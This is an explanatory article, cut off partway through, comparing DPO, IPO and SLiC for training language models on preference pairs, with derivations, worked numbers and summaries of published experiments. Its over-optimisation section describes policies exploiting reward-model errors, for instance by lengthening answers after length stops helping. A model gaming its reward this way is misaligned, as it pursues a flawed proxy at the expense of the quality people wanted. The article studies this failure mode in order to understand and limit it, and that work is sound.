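# Direct Preference Optimisation, Identity Preference Optimisation and Sequence Likelihood Calibration compared

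## Training a language model on preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) adjust a language model to people's preferences using a fixed collection of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one a judge preferred. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The three methods are simpler substitutes for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT, and take most of their vocabulary and much of their mathematics from it.

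### How a model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

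Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the model, which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01, and its natural log-probability is about −4.6. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so adding a token cannot raise it. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139, however good the response is.

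A raw log-probability is therefore a poor guide to quality, and preference methods usually compare it with the log-probability that a frozen reference model, π_ref, gives to the same response. The difference, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is positive where training has made the response more likely and negative where training has made it less likely. (The prompt is the same on both sides, so the formulas from here on omit it.)

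The reference model is usually produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token, by minimising −log π(y). Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers exclude the prompt tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. Because SFT only provides examples to imitate, its loss does not distinguish a response that is slightly worse than the example from one that is useless.

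### Where the pairs come from

Preference pairs supply that missing comparison. They are easier to produce than exemplary answers because people can usually judge which of two responses is better more readily than they can write a good one. In the classic procedure, the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt and a person picks one. The preferred response is called y_w (for "winner") and the rejected one y_l (for "loser"). Labellers often use a graded scale, which had eight points in some early projects. Developers generally reduce the rating to a binary choice before training, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. The label is also purely relative, so both responses may be wrong even though one is preferred.

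Human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. Many developers now have a strong language model judge the responses instead. Others build pairs in which they already know which response is better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion.

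### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from such choices, a training method needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(y), its reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference in reward:

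P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose one response has reward 2 and the other reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the judge should prefer the first response about 73 times in 100. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same figure, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent, and no finite difference gives 100 per cent.

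The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong because it requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A is preferred to B at odds of three to one, and B to C at three to one, then A must be preferred to C at nine to one. Real judges may not behave this way. Lambert lists circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, among the ways practice can depart from the theory.

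### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF uses the pairs in two steps. In the first, developers fit a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They choose its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, which means minimising

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))

averaged over the dataset. When the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. When it puts the rejected response ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31.

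In the second step the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence. This is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The regularisation coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from.

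Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy to the kinds of response that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. They also note that the procedure is computationally demanding. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's parameters. They instead use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and must keep sampling from the model throughout training.

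The objective nonetheless has an exact solution on paper:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign turns the problem into minimising the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β. Moving the reward term inside the logarithm multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(r(y)/β). Dividing these products by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the KL divergence between the policy and this re-weighted reference, minus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the re-weighted reference.

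A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model in pursuit of reward. Suppose only two responses exist, A with reward 2 and B with reward 1, and the reference model gives A a probability of 20 per cent. The optimal policy raises this to 22 per cent with β = 10, 40 per cent with β = 1, and 99.98 per cent with β = 0.1. If the reference model gave A zero probability, the optimal policy would too, whatever A's reward.

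For a real model, Z is a sum over every possible response. There are far too many responses to compute this sum, so RLHF approximates the solution with reinforcement learning. DPO uses the same formula in a way that makes Z cancel.

### Over-optimisation

The reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. The resulting fall in true quality is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3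 billion parameters on the rest. The score from a smaller model is called the proxy reward. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both scores as each policy moved away from its starting point.

The proxy reward went on climbing while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL

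R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β in this curve to their measurements. This β is unrelated to the regularisation coefficient β in the RLHF objective, which they set to zero in most of their runs. Roughly, α controls the initial climb and the fitted β controls how soon the losses overtake it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

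Selecting for a high proxy score also selects responses that the proxy scores too highly by chance, so the true gain is smaller than the apparent one. In the simple cases that Gao and colleagues worked out, this noise alone slows the improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy leaving the range of responses on which they had trained the proxy. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping. This is their interpretation of the curve, and they did not test it separately, but it fits their finding that larger proxies had a smaller fitted β.

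They also varied the KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, much as it would have if training had ended early, but its gold reward at a given KL divergence was no higher. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The gold reward is also another model's score, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

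*Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book describes a familiar pattern in practice where training runs look healthy, with the reward still rising, while scores on outside evaluations peak and then decline.

How far a policy can safely move from the reference model depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly as √(log M). Their theory gives a limit proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference model. The sensible value of K therefore grows only with log M, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises it by the same amount. The exact curve is somewhat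 uncertain, since log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but steeply diminishing returns clearly fit the data better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The study did not train any policies, and instead picked the best of many sampled responses or applied the re-weighting formula above to a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt.

### What offline methods leave out

The second step of RLHF uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the policy as it trains. (People who build preference datasets use the term more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.) An offline method trains on a fixed dataset without sampling new responses. In most experiments that compare them, DPO, IPO and SLiC are offline and use no separate reward model. A training step resembles one in SFT. It computes the log-probabilities of two stored responses, uses them to calculate a loss, and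 updates the model. Developers can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory.

The drawback of this saving is that the labels cover only the responses in the dataset. When an offline method shifts probability towards responses that nobody compared, it generates no samples that would reveal the shift and has no reward model to score them.

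Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the three methods in a common form. Each applies a loss to β times a single quantity, the log-ratio gap:

ρ = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

The gap ρ measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. DPO applies a logistic loss to ρ, IPO a squared distance from a fixed target, and SLiC a hinge loss, which drops to zero once ρ passes a margin. Training begins with the policy identical to the reference model, so ρ starts at zero for every pair, and the loss determines how strongly and how far training moves it.

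## Direct Preference Optimisation: a logistic loss on the preference gap

The formula for the optimal policy gives the best policy for a given reward. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, inverts the formula to get a reward from a policy. Any policy is optimal for some reward, so a developer can fit that reward to the preference pairs by adjusting the policy itself.

### From the optimal policy to the loss

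With its normalising term written out, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is still too large a sum to compute, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and so share the same Z, which cancels:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log[π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] = βρ

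The probability that a judge prefers y_w is therefore σ(βρ). DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and chooses its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

−log σ(βρ)

averaged over the dataset. This is the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with βρ in place of the difference in reward.

The earlier example with two responses illustrates the cancellation. A had reward 2, B had reward 1, and the reference model gave A a probability of 20 per cent. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 40.5 per cent. The log-ratio is log(0.405/0.2) = 0.70 for A and log(0.595/0.8) = −0.30 for B. Each is 1.30 below the true reward because log Z is 1.30, so the difference between the log-ratios is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the rewards.

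The quantity β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Among rewards that differ only by such constants, only the one with Z = 1 has the implicit form. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry.

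### What an update does

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the loss on one pair is

−β σ(−βρ) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The weight σ(−βρ) scales this push, and it equals the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when ρ is zero. If the implicit reward favours the rejected response by 2, the weight is 0.88. If it favours the preferred response, the weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore contribute little to the gradient, though their weight never reaches zero.

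Without the weight, the objective would be the difference log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), which training can increase without limit by making the rejected response less and less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this as a baseline under the name "unlikelihood". On summarisation it produced strings of repeated words, mostly "when", and they left it out of their main comparisons on summarisation and dialogue.

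The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that DPO gives every token in a response the same weight, and so does not single out the sentence that made the response better or worse. This problem is partly reduced when two responses open with identical words, because the gradients for those words cancel.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the preferred response and −115 to the rejected one, so the rejected response is more likely. The table shows the effect of one update on this pair. The update is much larger than a real one so that the changes are visible.

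| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| log π(y_w) | −120 | −118 |
| log π(y_l) | −115 | −117 |
| Log-ratio gap ρ | 0 | 2 − (−2) = 4 |
| βρ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss, −log σ(βρ) | 0.693 | 0.513 |
| Weight, σ(−βρ) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The loss has fallen by a quarter, but under the policy the rejected response is still e (about 2.7) times as likely as the preferred one, down from 148 times. DPO's loss measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model's ranking, regardless of what that ranking was. The preferred response becomes the more likely one only when ρ exceeds 5, which corresponds to a loss below 0.474.

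If the reference model already ranks the two responses correctly, a low loss guarantees that the trained model does too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this for any loss of 0.6 or less. It also holds for any loss below 0.693, because ρ is then positive and increases the reference model's existing margin for the preferred response.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

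Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF, in that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. This equivalence concerns only the optimal policy, not how training reaches it. Applying it to people's actual preferences assumes that those preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the data cover the responses the policy might give, and that training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

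Real preferences often violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, but that alone does not make RLHF and DPO give different results. RLHF's reward model and DPO fit the same Bradley–Terry formula to the same pairs, so they arrive at the same imperfect fit, and neither recovers what the judges prefer. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) first state this equivalence between the methods for preferences that fit the model perfectly, then note that it holds more generally.

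In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give an exact test of whether preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. They fit only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. Circular preferences fail this test, but so do many that rank the responses consistently. For example, if judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by three to one, the ranking is consistent but the log-odds add up to log 3, or 1.10. A larger model cannot fix this, because no assignment of one score to each response reproduces these preferences.

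In such a case, DPO learns the nearest Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the loss measures the KL divergence between the real preference rates and the predicted ones, averaged over pairs according to how often the dataset compares them. In the three-to-one example, with equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 68 per cent for A over B and for B over C, and 82 per cent for A over C. The true figure is 75 per cent for all three pairs, so the model gets the order right but the strengths of the preferences wrong.

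Pooling different people's labels can also change the order. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) treats the labels for a prompt as votes. If every annotator ranks all the responses and the reference model gives them equal probability, DPO's optimal policy orders them by Borda count, in which a response earns a point each time an annotator places it above another. Suppose three annotators rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. B earns seven points and A six, so DPO makes B the most likely response even though three of the five annotators prefer A to B.

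Such disagreement is common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers and experts differ widely on individual items, based on 10,461 comparisons that were each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. Few preference datasets keep several people's separate labels for one item, so developers can seldom check how well the premise holds in their own data. They also can't easily separate the groups afterwards. According to a result cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise labels are not enough to identify the mix of preferences behind them, which requires rankings of at least three responses.

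Coverage fails on any real dataset because a prompt has far more possible responses than labelled ones. Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee for the global minimum extends only to pairs compared in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs the reference model to cover every policy that training might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

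The DPO loss may have no global minimum. Holliday and colleagues count a win for one response over another whenever at least one annotator preferred it, and show that DPO has a single finite optimum when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of annotator preferences meet this condition. A dataset with one pair per prompt and one label per pair never meets it, because no chain leads from the losing response back to the winning one. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as ρ grows, a weakness that IPO is designed to remove.

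Even when an optimum exists, the model may be unable to represent it. The formula for the optimal policy assumes that training can set the probability of each response independently, but changing a language model's parameters affects the probabilities of many responses at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability, and the policy has a single parameter, θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

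If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO fits that pair by raising θ. With β = 1, the probabilities end up near 67, 9 and 24 per cent, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even though the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly and are unlimited in number. RLHF would avoid the error, because a separate reward model can learn all three rewards and the policy would then lower θ. A one-parameter policy is much simpler than a language model, so the example proves that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. RLHF also does not always do better when the model is limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case in which RLHF ends with the better policy and another in which DPO does.

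Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also fails whenever the reference model favours a rejected response so strongly that even the optimal RLHF policy prefers it. The pair in the table is such a case if the true difference in reward is 0.4. The RLHF optimum then has ρ = 0.4/0.1 = 4, which leaves the preferred response behind by 1 in log-probability. But DPO's loss, averaged over many judgements of that pair, is lowest at the same point. The derivation never assumes that the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly, so this is better seen as a limitation that the two methods share. It matters most where the reference model is poor or β is large.

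Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact. But they report that in practice, two-stage training with fresh samples has consistently beaten purely offline methods in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one, so a good reward model is easier to learn from the same pairs than a good policy.

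### The original experiments

Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023 suggested the opposite. They compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and did little tuning.

The first task was to continue a film review so that it was positive. This task had the advantage that the true reward, a sentiment classifier's score, was known. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They formed all six pairs for each opening and marked the higher-scoring continuation in each pair as preferred. They ran 22 training runs across DPO, PPO and other methods, varying how close each run kept the policy to the reference model. Every 100 steps they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

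DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. Errors in a reward model cannot explain that result, so PPO must have optimised the reward less well, at least with these settings. The task favoured DPO because the texts were short, there was only one quality to optimise and the labels had no noise.

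The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and preference labels that other researchers had collected from people. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO's win rate was about 61 per cent and PPO's 57 per cent, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures PPO's win rate fell, at worst to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the same policies had lower win rates, 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO.

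Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students, also judged the summaries as a check on GPT-4's verdicts. They chose DPO's summary over PPO's in 58 per cent of 272 judgements, with sampling error alone of about six points either way. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54 per cent of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary but only 47 per cent when they did not, so the winner depended on the wording of the instructions. GPT-4 agreed with the volunteers about as often as they agreed with one another, in roughly two cases out of three.

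The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations that each end in a labelled pair of responses. No suitable SFT model existed, so the researchers made a reference model by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the preferred responses in the test data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It matched or beat the method of sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest.

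The comparison used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for a well-trained PPO model, because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat the original Pythia model. The judge, GPT-4, was also fallible. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model gave the correct answer and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", but GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer of 11.

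On dialogue, DPO reached its best win rate fairly early in training and then declined slightly. Rafailov and colleagues described the improvement as fairly stable, but they also asked how over-optimisation would appear in a method without a separate reward model, and whether this small decline was an example. They left the question open. Only the sentiment task had a known true reward, while GPT-4's judgements were the only measure of quality on dialogue. The decline would have looked much the same whether the policy had begun to exploit errors in its implicit reward or the win rate was fluctuating normally.

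## Identity Preference Optimisation: a fixed target for the preference gap

When a prompt has only one response pair, labelled once, DPO's loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap ρ grows, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced this weakness to the quantity that RLHF and DPO both maximise. In October 2023 they proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which replaces that quantity with one that cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss moves every gap towards the same finite target, 1/(2τ), where τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, written as β in the RLHF objective.

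### Why a certain preference cancels the penalty

The argument starts from what a reward means under the Bradley–Terry model. If y beats y′ with probability P, the odds are P/(1 − P), and the logarithm of the odds is the difference in reward:

log[P/(1 − P)] = r(y) − r(y′)

If we average both sides over opponents y′ drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the dataset's responses, the right-hand side becomes r(y) minus a constant. The constant does not affect the optimal policy, so a policy that maximises average reward also maximises its average log-odds of beating a response from μ. This is true of RLHF, and of DPO because it has the same optimum.

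Log-odds have no upper limit, and they are infinite when a response's chance of winning is 100 per cent. Raising that chance from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.31, more than five times as much, although it changes the result of fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

If judges always prefer y to y′, only an infinite difference in reward fits their choices. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y against y′ by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/τ), which is then infinite however large τ is, so y′ gets zero probability. The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it stays finite. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, a policy that always produces y has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69τ while the gain in reward is unlimited.

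People rarely agree unanimously on which response is better, but a small sample of labels can make it look as if they do. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer y. A single label is always unanimous, and one time in five it favours the less popular response. Three labels all agree 52 per cent of the time, and five labels 33 per cent. DPO's optimum would be ρ = (log 4)/β if it were fitted to the true rate, but it is infinite when fitted to one label.

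Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, argue that in practice developers can expect only one label, or at most a few, for each pair. They prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, every policy that minimises DPO's loss has an infinite gap on every pair, for any β above zero. They say β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change it.

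### Replacing log-odds with win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write a general objective, called ΨPO, that leaves open how much a given chance of winning is worth:

E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy generates y, the opponent y′ comes from μ, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function, which gives the method its name. The policy then maximises its average chance of beating a response from μ, minus the KL penalty. The solution has the familiar form:

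π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ)

where g(y) is the average win rate of y against opponents from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly presents IPO as RLHF with a different reward, the average win rate against responses from the reference model.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the win rates of two responses can differ by at most 1. The optimal policy can therefore change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), whatever the judges prefer, which is 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. The developer now sets this limit by choosing τ, though a small τ still permits a very large change.

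Win rates also exist for any set of preferences, including circular ones, so IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Even without it, IPO can rank responses in the same order as DPO. The Borda count, which determined DPO's order in the earlier example of five annotators, is the average win rate on another scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. If the reference model also gives every response equal probability, the DPO and IPO rankings are identical.

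In that example, B has an average win rate of 63 per cent and A 57 per cent, if each response counts as even against itself. IPO therefore makes B the most likely response, as DPO does, but it changes the distance between responses. Under IPO, raising a win rate against an opponent from 99 to 99.9 per cent counts for 0.009, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent counts for 0.1.

### From win rates to a loss on pairs

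IPO's objective still contains two things a developer does not have, the true win rates and a way to maximise the objective without reinforcement learning. The derivation removes both. As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the normalising term, so the optimal policy satisfies

ρ(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ

for every pair, where ρ(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap with y in the place of the preferred response. One could train the policy to satisfy these equations by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs from μ. The optimal policy brings this loss to zero. No other policy does so if μ covers every response that the reference model can give, a condition that no real dataset meets.

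The win rates are still unknown, but a label can stand in for them. Let I be 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 if the judge prefers y′. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the loss

E[(ρ(y, y′) − I/τ)²]

differs from the one with the true win rates only by a constant. This is surprising, because for any particular pair the average of I is P(y beats y′), which is not the difference between the two win rates.

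The substitution works because ρ(y, y′) can be written as s(y) − s(y′), where s(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] depends only on y. When we expand the squares, the only term that involves both the policy and the labels is the average of ρI. The labels average to g(y) for a fixed y and to 1 − g(y′) for a fixed y′, so the average of ρI equals the average of s(y)(2g(y) − 1). Replacing I with g(y) − g(y′) gives the same result, since the average of g over μ is one half.

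This step requires the two responses to be independent draws from the same distribution. Some datasets break this condition by design. In those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, a large model wrote the preferred responses and a small model wrote the rejected ones. A developer can still minimise IPO's loss on such data, but the proof that this maximises a win rate no longer applies.

Each labelled pair provides two terms, because either response can take the place of y. With y_w first, the label is 1 and the gap is ρ. With y_l first, the label is 0 and the gap is −ρ. Their average is

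½[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

One term is lowest at a gap of 1/τ and the other at zero, so their average is lowest halfway between. The last part is a constant, which leaves IPO's loss on a pair:

(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has a turning point at the target gap. Its slope, 2(ρ − 1/(2τ)), is negative below the target, so training widens the gap, and positive above it, so training narrows the gap.

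The version of the paper published in 2024 multiplies the loss by τ. This keeps the minimum in the same place but makes every run start with a slope of −1 instead of −1/τ. Papers also define β differently. In the common form of the three losses, IPO's is (βρ − 1)² and its target is 1/β, so β = 0.1 means τ = 0.05. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) instead uses β for τ, so its target is 1/(2β), half as large for the same β.

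IPO is a form of regression because its loss is a squared error. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) works this out for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, apart from the normalising term. For these policies, the ordinary least squares formula, with the same target for every pair, gives the best weights exactly. Changing τ only rescales the weights, so halving τ doubles every weight.

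A fixed target limits what the policy can learn as well as how far it can overfit. In the earlier pair, the reference model made the rejected response 148 times as likely as the preferred one, a difference of 5 in log-probability. With τ = 0.05 the target is 10, and a policy that reaches it makes the preferred response 148 times as likely as the rejected one. With τ = 0.25 the target is only 2, so IPO's loss is lowest when the policy still makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one.

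### Two responses and one label

The smallest useful example has two responses, y₁ and y₂, that are equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the dataset. If judges always prefer y₁, its average win rate is 75 per cent, because half of its comparisons are with itself and count as ties. The win rate of y₂ is 25 per cent. The log-probability gap between them is then 0.5/τ, so IPO's optimal policy gives y₁ a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), while DPO's gives it a probability of 1.

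If instead a share p of judges prefers y₁, IPO's optimal gap is (p − ½)/τ and DPO's is log[p/(1 − p)]/τ. The table compares the optimal gap when 80 per cent of judges prefer y₁ with the optimal gap given only a single label for y₁.

| KL coefficient τ | DPO, true rate of 80% | DPO, one label | IPO, true rate of 80% | IPO, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
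| 0.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

With a single label, raising τ does not change DPO's optimum but brings IPO's steadily closer to the reference model. The error from the small sample is therefore worst for DPO when τ is large, which is when the developer most wants the policy to stay close to that model. At τ = 10, the error moves DPO's optimum from 53.5 to 100 per cent and IPO's by half a percentage point. In the one case in five where the label is wrong, the single-label optima favour the response that most people like less by the same amounts.

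At τ = 0.1, the default value of β in the original DPO experiments, the sampling error hardly affects DPO, because even the correct optimum almost always produces y₁. IPO's one-label optimum is also close to certainty at this value. The columns don't compare the methods' strength fairly, because at the same τ, IPO always stays closer to the reference model, as win rates span a narrower range than log-odds. If the true preference rates were known, a developer could get much of the same effect from DPO by raising β, but DPO has no way to achieve it from pairs with one label.

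### Tests on small sets of responses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandits, which are problems with a fixed list of options and no prompt. Their policy chose among three responses, a, b and c, and had one adjustable number for each. They trained it for 18,000 steps with each loss at several values of τ and repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

In the first dataset each pair appeared once, and *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *a* beat *c*. DPO converged to a policy that always produced *a*, at every τ. IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large. If the reference model gives the responses equal probability, IPO's optimal policy gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 45, 32 and 23 per cent at τ = 1, and the probability of *a* rises to 96 per cent at τ = 0.1. The gaps cannot all equal the target, because the gap between *a* and *c* is the sum of the other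 two. In the least-squares solution, the gap is two-thirds of the target for each neighbouring pair and four-thirds for *a* and *c*.

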